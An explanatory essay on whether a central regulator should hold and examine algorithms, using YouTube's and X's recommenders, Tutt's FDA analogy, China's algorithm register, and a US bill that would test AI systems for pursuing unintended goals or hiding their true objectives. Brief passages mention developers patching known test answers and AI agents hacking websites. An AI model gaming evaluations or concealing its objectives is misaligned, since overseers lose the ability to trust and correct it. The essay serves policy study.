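# Should a central authority hold and examine algorithms? The proposal for an algorithm regulator and its difficulties

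## What lodging an algorithm with a regulator would involve

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows. Some algorithms are programs that people wrote line by line, like the rules tax software uses to calculate what someone owes. Others are trained models, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusted while processing many examples. Companies and public offices use both kinds to decide, rank, predict and act, and one algorithm can affect many people at once.

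One proposal for governing such algorithms would have their owners lodge them with a central public body, whose staff would examine what the designers built them to pursue. The proposal leaves several questions open, including what the owner hands over, what the staff do with it, and whether the owner has to wait for their verdict.

A recommender system, an algorithm that chooses and orders what a user sees, is a useful case for these questions. The main example below is YouTube's, because Google's engineers have described it in some detail. X, formerly Twitter, is a better source for seeing what the code itself looks like. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

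### The parts of a recommender system

Large video sites typically fill a page in four stages, according to *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on YouTube's ranker. First, a program cuts the whole catalogue down to a short list of candidates. A model then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate, such as whether she would click and how long she would watch. A ranking function turns those predictions into a single score per video. Finally, further rules adjust the order, for instance to keep the page varied.

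In its simplest form the ranking function is a weighted sum,

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each *s* is a predicted behaviour and each *w* is a multiplier that fixes how much the behaviour counts. X (2026) documents a formula of this type for its own feed. Its model predicts fifteen things a user might do with a post, from liking it to reporting its author, and the hostile actions carry negative multipliers.

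The source code is the human-readable text of the programs that do all this. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) put the version they studied at roughly 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. The training data is the record from which the models learn, in this case what viewers clicked, watched, skipped and rated. Wu and colleagues describe YouTube's ranker as training continuously on the past few days of viewing. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers inside a model that largely determine how it behaves. YouTube's ranker has only about ten thousand weights, while a large language model has billions.

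Settings are values that engineers choose and can change without rewriting the code or retraining a model: thresholds, block lists, the multipliers in a ranking formula. (Engineers often call those multipliers "weights" too, which invites confusion with the numbers inside a model.) In X's code, for example, one factor marks down posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. The code gives it a default of 0.75, but as Bekavac and Mayer point out, the production system may override the default with some other value. Platforms change their multipliers often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

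The live service is everything running together on the company's machines, with new data arriving all the time. It may include several versions of an algorithm at once. Wu and colleagues train each version of their ranker on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, so that they can compare many experimental versions with the one in production. Two people using the service at the same moment may get results from different rankers, so a duty to lodge "the algorithm" would have to specify which one.

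In January 2026 TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, licensed the app's recommender to a new, mostly American-owned company for TikTok's American business. Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, promised that the new company would review the source code, retrain the recommender on American users' data and keep it in a cloud run by the software firm Oracle. Retraining can change a recommender's weights without changing any of its code, so the same code can produce two recommenders that behave differently. In a May letter to the company, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked separately which models ByteDance had licensed, who would train them and on what data, and whether ByteDance had copied the code across once or kept some continuing oversight of it.

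### Three things called the objective

"What is this algorithm for?" has at least three possible answers, and they can all be different.

The company states its algorithm's purpose in a sentence of ordinary language. YouTube's help pages, for example, list two goals for its recommender: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction.

A computer cannot maximise a purpose stated in words, so designers write an objective function, a quantity that they tell the system to make as large or as small as possible. That quantity can differ from the purpose, as YouTube's own account of its history shows. Its recommender at first treated a click as a sign that a viewer would like a video. By 2011 the company had noticed that a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one misleading thumbnail after another and enjoy none of the videos.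 It added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell 20%. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". YouTube could have described its purpose in the same words throughout, even though it twice changed the quantity it used to represent that purpose.

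Older practices also persisted for a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes YouTube's ranker as "myopic", meaning that it still scored videos by their expected immediate engagement, so "long-term satisfaction" would have been a poor description of what it measured.

The ranker that Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 comes closer. Its main reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over future visits with later ones counting for less, and the designers maximise it subject to minimum levels for other, secondary goals. For the simple case of a single goal they prove that the best order comes from scoring each video by

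p(click) / (p(click) + p(abandon)) × lift.

Here p(click) is the chance that the viewer clicks on the video when she reaches it in the list, p(abandon) is the chance that she gives up on the page at that point, and lift is the extra future reward expected if she clicks rather than leaves. One invented video has a click chance of 0.2, an abandon chance of 0.1 and a lift of 3, which gives a score of 2. Another has a click chance of 0.1, the same abandon chance and a lift of 5, which gives a score of 2.5. The second video ranks above the first, although viewers are half as likely to click on it.

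But trained networks produce all three numbers in that formula, so the learned objective matters too. A model's learned objective is the quantity that its choices turn out to raise, which may differ from its objective function. Satisfaction is hard to observe because most viewers never fill in a survey. YouTube therefore trained another model to predict the answers they would have given, and YouTube holds back some of the real answers to check the predictions.

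Suppose the viewers who answer the survey are mostly fans, who give five stars to any channel they already follow. The survey model would learn to treat familiarity as satisfaction. A ranker that took its reward from that model would learn to favour familiar channels, so the site would in effect be maximising familiarity. The site's operators would still mean what they wrote on the help page, and the code would still contain an instruction to maximise satisfaction. Checking the model against held-back answers would not reveal the error, because those answers come from the same fans.

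This case is made up, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. Mohsen Foroughifar, who teaches business technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may end up biased, whatever else its designers take into account. How often a large recommender learns an objective that differs greatly from its objective function is a separate empirical question.

The objective also may not all be in one formula. YouTube demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, even when viewers like them (some people report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat). Classifiers trained on human ratings identify these videos. According to YouTube, after the demotions began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Someone who had studied only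 the satisfaction score would have missed one of the stronger influences on what people saw.

### What an owner could lodge

The least a company could file is a description of its algorithm. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires platforms to publish something similar, a plain-language account of the main parameters of their recommenders. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a fuller form for the most capable AI models, covering size, computing power, the source of the training data, the general design and the uses. An examiner can look for gaps in a description, compare it with what other companies file and find out whom to contact when something goes wrong, but cannot tell from the description alone whether it is true.

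Test reports would give an examiner further evidence. When YouTube first replaced its hand-built ranking formula with the learned one, Wu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.21% over the old system, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. An examiner could use such a report to judge whether the experiment was sound and whether the company measured the right thing. For instance, an average gain in satisfaction would not show how the change affected thirteen-year-olds.

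With the source code she can trace how the parts connect, see which predictions enter the score, and find rules that the description left out. But she usually cannot work out what a given viewer would see. X's January 2026 release had this limitation. X withheld the multipliers "for security reasons", and Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that outsiders had the code but lacked the model needed to run it.

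Weights fill much of that gap. Together with the code, they let an examiner run the model on inputs of her choosing and look at its internal activity while it runs. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), she can also calculate which small changes to an input would make the model fail, trace the internal mechanisms behind a bad output, and train the model a little further to bring out dormant harmful abilities. The weights must be those of the model actually in use. In May 2026 X added a trained model to its release, which allows outsiders to run the ranking from end to end, but X labels that model "mini".

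The most an owner could lodge is a running copy of the system, with its code, weights, settings and supporting services, on a machine the examiner can use. The examiner could then invent a viewer, perhaps a teenager who has just watched two videos about dieting, and see what the system recommends to that viewer over a simulated month. A running copy is also the hardest thing to supply, because a recommender needs a catalogue to recommend from and viewing histories to work on.

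Auditors classify access differently from this scale. With black-box access, they can only try inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets them see the code, the weights and the internal activity. (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code as part of white-box access, but Casper and colleagues group it with documentation and training data under "outside-the-box" access.) A running copy behind a locked interface gives only black-box access, and a regulator can get a rough version of that without anything being lodged, by opening accounts on the live site.

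Researchers disagree somewhat about how much black-box access is worth, though they can both be right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers find the failures they thought to look for, and a developer who knows the tests can patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which examiners can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. A regulator would therefore not strictly need to hold an algorithm to examine it closely.

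### Holding, examining and approving

Holding an algorithm, examining it and approving it are separate powers, and a public body could have any combination of them.

A body that only holds algorithms can be useful. If a recommender does harm in March, a copy lodged in February is evidence of what the company was running, even if nobody had opened the file until then. A store of the code, the weights or both is a repository, while a register holds only descriptions. Neither has to be open to the public. Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), borrows a scale from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale that grades disclosure by its depth, how many people receive it and how soon. A company might therefore reveal everything about its system to a few outside experts and nothing to anyone else.

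Under inspection on demand, a regulator would not hold algorithms but could examine one on its owner's premises or systems when it had a reason to. The Digital Services Act goes part of the way by letting regulators require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems.

Pre-market approval is by far the strongest of these powers. It prevents a company from releasing a product until the regulator agrees, and Tutt's proposed agency would have this power over certain algorithms. A duty to file before release is easily confused with pre-market approval, but it doesn't require the regulator's agreement. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register their models before deployment, but they rule out licensing, so a developer could release a model once it had filed the form.

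Examination can turn into approval even if nobody intended it to. In a hypothetical case that Markey puts to TikTok's new American company, ByteDance sends over a malicious update labelled as an urgent security fix. The company can release it at once to protect its users, or hold it back while reviewers go through the code. If review must come first, the reviewers have a veto for as long as they are reading, even if their legal role is only to examine the code.

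People hold three broad positions on the proposal. Some want a central repository with staff who examine what it holds. Some want only a central register, like the one the Cyberspace Administration of China already runs. Others want no central store and would rely on inspection on demand, private audit and liability in the courts. They disagree on five questions: whether examination can find an algorithm's objective, whether one body could cope with the number of algorithms, whether companies' secrets would be safe with that body, whether a finding would still hold after the algorithm's next update, and how to bring in algorithms already in use.

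## The case for a central body that holds and examines algorithms

Supporters of a central body first point out that a company can at least investigate what its algorithm maximises, while the people the algorithm affects usually cannot. If a search engine pushes a small shop to the fifth page of its results, the shop's owner sees only that sales have fallen.

Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale based a proposal on this difference in "Federal Search Commission?" (2008), an article about search engines. They argued that competition would not reliably correct a manipulated ranking, because users who never see the missing result have no reason to switch to a rival. They also accepted that publishing a ranking method would help spammers exploit it. A public body that examined the method in confidence would avoid both problems.

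Ryan Calo, a law professor, made a related argument about robots in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He complained, as Tutt notes, that discussions of driverless cars rarely drew on experience with drones, though the two raise similar questions of safety and privacy. Calo's commission would mostly have advised other bodies. Tutt applied the same argument for pooling expertise to algorithms in general and proposed an agency with far more power.

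### Why examine before release

"An FDA for Algorithms" takes its name from the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that decides which drugs companies may sell. Tutt wants an equivalent because trained models can fail in ways that their makers neither predict nor fully explain. In 2011 IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers had several possible explanations: Watson gave little weight to category headings, some American towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. They did not know which was right and had no ready way to teach Watson to avoid the mistake.

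Tutt expected systems like the one on the quiz show to drive cars, assist surgeons and run power grids, where mistakes would matter more. Courts could in principle deal with the resulting harms afterwards, as they do with faulty ladders, but he doubted they would do it well. If a hiring program turns down more women than men, the cause might be a programmer's typo, skewed training data, discrimination in the wider society that the data reflect, or chance. Even a judge who found the cause might have to divide the blame between a firm that wrote the code, another that sold the data and a third whose staff confirmed each decision. Judges also have no settled idea of what would make an algorithm careless. After a self-driving car crashed, an investigator would need to know whether it did so on purpose to avoid a worse crash.

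Lawsuits and bad publicity eventually drive most dangerous products off the market, but Tutt thinks they would work too slowly for algorithms. An algorithm that does small harms over a long period, or a grave harm very rarely, does not produce the steady run of obvious accidents that drives customers away and attracts lawyers. Someone with the right expertise therefore has to examine algorithms before they are released.

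### Which algorithms, and what test

Tutt's proposed agency would examine only some algorithms. It would first sort them by how well people can predict and explain what they do, and he offers a possible scale.

| Type | Nickname | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White box | Follows fixed instructions and is entirely deterministic |
| 1 | Grey box | Not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain the variation |
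| 2 | Black box | Behaviour emerges that people find difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself, and then improve itself again |

A tax calculator is type 0, and Tutt would leave it and the vast majority of other algorithms alone, requiring approval only for the most opaque, complex and dangerous. In 2017 he thought type 4 was probably a long way off. By November 2026 at least one member of the House of Representatives was planning a bill to prohibit models of that type until federal safeguards were in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

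The scale measures opacity, not danger. YouTube's recommender would probably count as type 2, but Tutt writes that programs that predict which films people want to watch are not necessarily dangerous if they fail, so his agency might well have allowed it. A regulator concerned about a recommender's effects on a whole population would need a broader idea of danger than the car crashes and surgical accidents Tutt mostly has in mind.

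The agency would set performance standards for the algorithms it did examine. Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car requires the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the car will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and cause fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. He took the figures from American roads in 2012. Even a developer whose cars had no fatal accidents would have to drive them roughly 265 million miles to show that they met the fatal-accident limit, because a fleet that averaged exactly 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles would have about one chance in twenty of covering that distance without any.

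His standard for a program that screens job applicants adapts the "80% rule" from American employment guidelines, under which the selection rate for one group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If the program picks 30% of the men who apply, it should pick at least 24% of the women. The owner of a share-trading program would have to report to investors a reliable forecast of how widely its returns will swing.

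An examiner could apply all of these standards without knowing the algorithm's objective, by counting crashes, comparing selection rates, or checking a forecast against past prices. Tutt suggests that the agency could promote designs that are easier to explain, but approval in his examples depends on what the algorithm does. His proposal is therefore easier to carry out than one that relies on finding objectives, but an examiner would catch a bad objective only if it led to a result that somebody had thought to measure.

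The agency could attach conditions to its approval. It might approve a driving algorithm only for cruise control on highways, and penalise anyone who sold it for use in towns. For less dangerous algorithms, Tutt would rely on disclosure, which he grades by how much it burdens the owner. At the lightest level, a private body would certify the code or the training data, so that both could stay secret. At an intermediate level, the owner would explain in general terms how the algorithm works, how well it works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies file reports with the American financial regulator. At the heaviest level, the agency could order the owner to disclose technical details, overriding state laws on trade secrets if public safety required it.

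Tutt's agency could therefore obtain a lot of information about algorithms, but he does not propose that it hold all of them. Owners seeking approval would submit evidence of safety, and other owners would disclose whatever the agency required for their type of algorithm.

### One agency, or several

Tutt rejects the option of leaving the job to the fifty US states, or to the federal agencies that already oversee cars, aircraft and trade, but sets out the case for it. States can try different rules and learn from each other. Critics of federal agencies also accuse them of pursuing a narrow mission whatever the side effects, of focusing on whichever risk is in the news, and of treating similar risks differently.

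He replies that a well-designed federal agency can avoid those faults by relying on experts and keeping its distance from politicians, and that an industry can capture state legislatures at least as easily. Algorithms also cross state lines, and a developer would probably prefer one national standard to fifty local ones.

Tutt also argues against dividing the work among existing federal agencies. The same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane. Two agencies could then reach different verdicts on it, and one might never learn what the other had found. They would also compete for the same few experts. This argument has become stronger since 2017, because general-purpose models now both answer medical questions and write software. Tutt would pattern the new body on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which brought together powers over consumer lending that had belonged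 to several agencies. He admits that an agency with broad powers is at risk of capture by the industry, but thinks dividing those powers would more likely lead to incoherence and inaction.

Matthew Scherer proposed a single agency with weaker powers in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). The agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would generally have to prove negligence. Companies could release a system without certification, but its designers and sellers would then be liable for any injuries it caused, however careful they had been, and a victim could recover the full sum from any one of them.

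Scherer's scheme would let a company confident in its product go ahead without waiting for approval. However, it relies on victims being able to sue. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless, but she must still show that the algorithm caused her injury, which Tutt expects to be one of the hardest things to prove. A rejected job applicant cannot benefit from a more generous liability rule if she does not know that an algorithm ranked her.

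### What drug approval teaches

Tutt answers sceptics mainly with the history of the FDA. The first federal food and drug law, passed in 1906, covered little beyond purity and labelling. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a sweetish liquid used as antifreeze, to make it easier for children to swallow. The mixture, which the company had not tested for toxicity, killed more than a hundred people, most of them children. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale.

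Under the 1938 law, doctors could still give patients an unapproved drug if they called it an experiment, and one American company used this exception to distribute tens of thousands of doses of the sedative thalidomide. The FDA held up the company's application for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal trials. During that year, evidence emerged that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and Congress then tightened the rules on trials.

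Tutt expects disasters to drive algorithm regulation in the same way, and he would prefer Congress to act before the first one. The history supports his view of the politics, but it is weaker evidence that an agency could tell a safe algorithm from a dangerous one. The FDA's reviewers could rely on controlled trials, in which some patients take the drug and others do not, and they often approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. That is encouraging for a regulator of opaque models, but it supports testing the models' effects and gives no particular reason to hold a copy of their code.

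The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, examined the comparison more closely in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report takes no position on whether America needs a new agency, but it finds that the FDA's strength comes from controlling entry to the market. A drug company cannot sell a drug without approval, so it has a strong reason to cooperate, whereas large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA has much less power and a worse record of using it successfully. Doctors and insurers provide a second check because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they think does not work, but AI has few equivalents so far.

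AI Now puts the most stress on the knowledge that regulation produces. Companies study how their drugs behave because they cannot sell them otherwise, and over time the FDA's demands have created a field of expertise. An algorithm regulator might have a similar effect even if it rarely rejected an algorithm, because owners would have to keep records that courts and other agencies could later use. This is the most persuasive argument for a central body because it doesn't depend on the examiners being cleverer than the engineers.

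The FDA also checks whether a drug works, while AI policy has mostly focused on whether a system is safe. AI Now wants developers to show what benefit their systems bring, so that a regulator can weigh it against the harm. The benefit of a painkiller is fairly clear, but if a recommender is very effective at keeping people watching, a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as a benefit. AI Now warns against measuring efficacy mainly by profit or growth.

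AI Now thinks the comparison works best for a finished product with a particular use. An examiner can run trials of a program that reads chest scans, but she cannot easily list in advance all the harms that might come from a general-purpose model that other companies will build into thousands of products. For such models, AI Now suggests borrowing instead from the way financial regulators treat risks to the whole system. This distinction weakens part of Tutt's case for a single agency, because if the evidence is clearest for finished products, an agency that already knows medicine may judge the scan reader better than one that knows algorithms. A central body could still examine the underlying model and pass on its findings. AI Now considers clear documentation of those models the minimum that examiners of finished products would need.

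The FDA's funding is also a warning for an algorithm regulator. Companies pay fees that fund the agency's reviews, and it must regularly submit its budgets to them. According to AI Now, this gives the industry leverage over its regulator. AI Now also blames regulatory hurdles for weakening competition among drug companies.

### The closest bill in Congress

By 2023 the idea had supporters inside the industry. AI Now records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that year that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. The subcommittee's senior members at the time, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill comes closer than Tutt's article to having owners hand over their algorithms.

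The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply whatever the programme requested, which could include the code, the training data, the weights, the software that runs the system, and details of its design and training. The duty would apply even to a developer that had only begun to take steps towards a training run. No one could release a covered system without complying, even as a free download, and the penalty would be at least $1 million per day of violation.

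The bill's computing-power threshold leaves out most of the algorithms that prompt calls for a central body. In 2016 YouTube's engineers reported that the models behind its recommendations had about a billion weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each example. By that rule, training a model of that size on a trillion examples would take less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power set by the threshold.

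The bill deals directly with the objectives of the systems it does cover. The programme must estimate the likelihood of certain incidents, including cases in which a system "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", or hides its true objectives from them. The department would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break the system's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

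Release would depend on taking part and handing over the material. It would not depend on the results. A developer whose model did badly in every test could still release it, so the bill stops short of pre-market approval. It also does not require an automatic deposit, since the department receives only what it asks for, though nothing in the text prevents it from asking every covered developer for everything. And the text has no rules on how the department should store the weights or protect trade secrets, a serious gap given what those files would be worth to a thief. (American regulators had earlier proposed, and then withdrew, a rule giving them access to trading firms' source code.)

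A narrower and more careful House bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have the Energy Department test models only for nuclear dangers, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide "secure access" and technical information, with protection for trade secrets.

As of June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter, in *S. 2938*, had recorded no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In late July the committee's chairman postponed work on AI legislation because senators could not agree on a package, the law firm Buchanan reported in *AI Legislative Status*. President Trump had meanwhile issued an executive order setting up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models.

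The sponsors tried again in September, after groups of AI agents had hacked into public websites. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before its autumn recess. Democrats won both chambers in November, but in early December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

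If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. They would be competing with other bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, relies on independent audits and incident reports and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. Any of these bills would normally need sixty votes in the Senate, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the Trump administration, which can veto them, has opposed binding safety mandates.

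### A deposit scheme that works: slot machines

Nevada has applied something close to the full proposal to slot machine programs for decades. Before selling a new machine to the state's casinos, a maker must get approval from the gambling regulators. The maker submits the program, source code for the parts specific to gambling, and an explanation of how the machine works. Private laboratories registered with the state now do much of the testing.

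The standard they apply is mostly arithmetic. A machine must choose its results at random, show the player the result it actually chose, and return at least 75% of the money wagered in the long run. The expected return on a one-dollar bet is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability,

return = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ,

where each *a* is a prize in dollars and each *p* is the chance of winning it. An invented machine that pays $5 one time in ten and $30 one time in a hundred returns 0.50 + 0.30, or 80 cents on the dollar, and passes. An examiner with the code can work this out exactly and does not have to guess what the maker intended.

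The state also checks the machines after approval. Inspectors visit casinos unannounced and compare the digital signature of the program in a machine with that of the approved version. The signature is a short string of characters, calculated from the program, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. The people doing the checking have been the weak point. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his inside knowledge to rig slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

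Even so, the scheme is workable, largely because of conditions particular to slot machines. Only a limited number of companies make them, and all need a licence. The machines stand on casino floors, where an inspector can open them. An approved program stays the same until its maker submits a new one, and the rules concern a few properties that examiners can calculate or test.

A large recommender has almost none of these features. YouTube could submit a copy of its ranker, but the ranker never stops training, so the signature of its weights would soon differ from that of the copy even if nobody had done anything wrong. An inspector would need another way to tell an ordinary update from a forbidden one, such as a change plan approved in advance. The inspector would also need a standard to apply, and there is no equivalent of the 75% rule for "long-term satisfaction".

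## The case for a central register of descriptions only

Nevada's regulators know who makes every slot machine in the state, because every maker needs a licence. Most governments have no comparable list of the algorithms that affect their citizens. Supporters of a central register think a government should list these algorithms, and who is responsible for each, before it tries to examine any of them.

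Company registers are the usual model. A company that registers must name someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so anyone suing it knows whom to serve. Food factories in America and chemical suppliers in Europe also file details with a regulator, and McKernon and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable AI models should do the same. When they wrote, in 2024, governments mostly relied on what developers chose to tell them.

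Running a register is much less demanding than running Tutt's proposed agency. The staff need a form, a way to contact the people who must fill it in, and a penalty for those who don't. They do not have to work out what objective a trained model has learned or keep a store of weights secure.

### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues would register only models above certain thresholds. In their example, a developer would have to register any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, that learned from at least 10¹⁴ tokens (words or fragments of words), or that uses at least 10¹² weights at a time. For models that specialise in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or hacking, the computing threshold would be 10²³ calculations. They chose numbers that would have exempted every model released before 2024. The computing thresholds would leave out YouTube's recommender,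 as would the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which also uses the figure of 10²⁶.

The form would begin with the company's name, address and emergency contact. The developer would then give the model's size and the computing power used to train it, each to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. It would tick boxes for the types of data, such as text or images of people, but would not have to reveal where the data came from, because developers guard their sources and would fight the requirement. The description of the model's design would be detailed enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones, but too general for a rival to copy. The developer would also describe its security, report the results of any tests it had already run, and explain in a few plain sentences what the model is for.

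Developers would have to file all of this before the public could use the model. Earlier filing would give a government more warning, and McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it. But developers abandon many models before finishing them, and early in training they cannot say much about what a model will be able to do.

Twice a year the developer would confirm that the entry was still accurate or correct it. The American government had proposed quarterly reports for advanced models in September 2024, which McKernon and colleagues thought would burden companies without telling officials much more. They also wanted to avoid requiring a new form for every version of a model. GPT-3, an early large language model, came in eight versions when OpenAI announced it and had at least fifty by 2024. Developers could therefore register a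 family of models together. They would need to file a full entry for a new version only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by about 20% in size, training data, computing power or some dangerous ability. Otherwise, they would only need to give its name.

This shortcut could miss important changes. McKernon and colleagues themselves point out that further training can greatly alter a model's behaviour while using little computing power, as when it turned GPT-3 from a program that continued a text into the conversational ChatGPT. Under the 20% rule, ChatGPT might have entered the register only as another name in the GPT-3 family, at least until the next half-yearly review.

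Only approved officials could read the entries, though the public could check whether a model was registered. A developer that failed to register would pay a fine, perhaps a percentage of its yearly turnover, but McKernon and colleagues expect most of the pressure to register to come from customers. Any business that used a model above the thresholds would have to check that it was registered or risk a fine, much as American employers must check that new staff are allowed to work in the country. A phone maker, for example, would demand proof of registration before building a model into its phones. Because customers would do this checking, the regulator would need fewer inspectors.

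McKernon and colleagues leave out licensing because they think nobody yet has tests good enough to base a licence on. They also insist that the register is not a pretext for excessive regulation. But the measures they say it could later support include licences, compulsory audits and off-switches, so a developer might reasonably suspect that registration was only a first step towards stricter regulation.

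### Documents that state what a system optimises

A regulator with one of these entries would know a model's purpose but not its objective function. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a document that covers both. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, but Gilbert and colleagues intend their reports for any system that its designers keep updating with new data.

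A Reward Report has six sections. The first identifies the system and the organisation that runs it. The second, on "optimization intent", is the most relevant to an algorithm regulator. The designers use it to explain what the system is for, list the quantities that make up its reward and justify each choice. They also list the figures they monitor but leave out of the reward, such as differences in performance between groups of people, and explain why. They then describe known cases in which similar systems earned their reward in ways nobody wanted.

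The next three sections cover the people the system affects and how they can contest its decisions, the engineering (including how the designers combined several goals into one score), and the tests. The last section lists the changes made so far and says when the designers will revise the report and what would make them revise it early, which could include a safety metric passing a set limit or a demand for an audit from a group with the power to make one.

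Gilbert and colleagues emphasize revision because a system can change the world it learns from. Navigation apps sent drivers through the Californian town of Los Gatos to save time, and the extra cars jammed its streets. A program that sends police patrols to places with many recorded arrests will lead to more arrests there, and those arrests enter its training data. So a description that was accurate at launch can become misleading even if nobody has changed the code.

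One full example of such a report, written with the chatbot's designers, covers BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022. Users could tell the chatbot when it had said something biased or irrelevant, and Meta planned to use their responses in later updates. The report therefore had to cover how often Meta would retrain the model, how it would measure success, which outputs would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use, all of which a regulator has more reason to ask about than the number of weights.

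If YouTube had kept a Reward Report on its recommender, the 2012 entry would have recorded that it added watch time because of misleading thumbnails. A regulator could have read that entry and, without seeing any code, asked whether people were staying up later to watch videos. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) similarly argues for recording changes because regulators could then give more specific guidance.

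However, designers can only describe what they know. In the invented example from the first section, where fans answered most of the surveys, YouTube's engineers would have reported in good faith that their system maximised satisfaction. The learned objective would have appeared in the report only if someone had already discovered it.

### China's register

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the Chinese internet, has run a register since 2022, beginning with a rule on recommendation algorithms that took effect that March. Article 24 covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway what people think or move them to act together. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the provider must file its own name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and the text it proposes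 to make public. Because the deadline falls after the launch, the provider does not need permission to start.

In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty entries, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that most of the public entries were a single page of short answers. Newspapers had reported that China's big internet companies shared the details of their algorithms with the state.

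One entry covered "hot search", the list of popular topics on the social network Weibo. It amounts to

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate.

The Weibo formula may well be accurate, but Sheehan and Du note that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. It leaves out how Weibo measures each kind of popularity, over what period, and whether its staff can remove a topic by hand.

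The entry for Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, is more informative. According to a translation in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, Douyin estimates how likely a user is to interact with each video from her past clicks, viewing time, likes and other behaviour. To vary what she sees, it also mixes in subjects she rarely watches and adds a random item to each batch. A researcher could test that last claim with a few new accounts. But the entry gives no multipliers, so readers can't tell whether a "like" counts for more than a minute of viewing.

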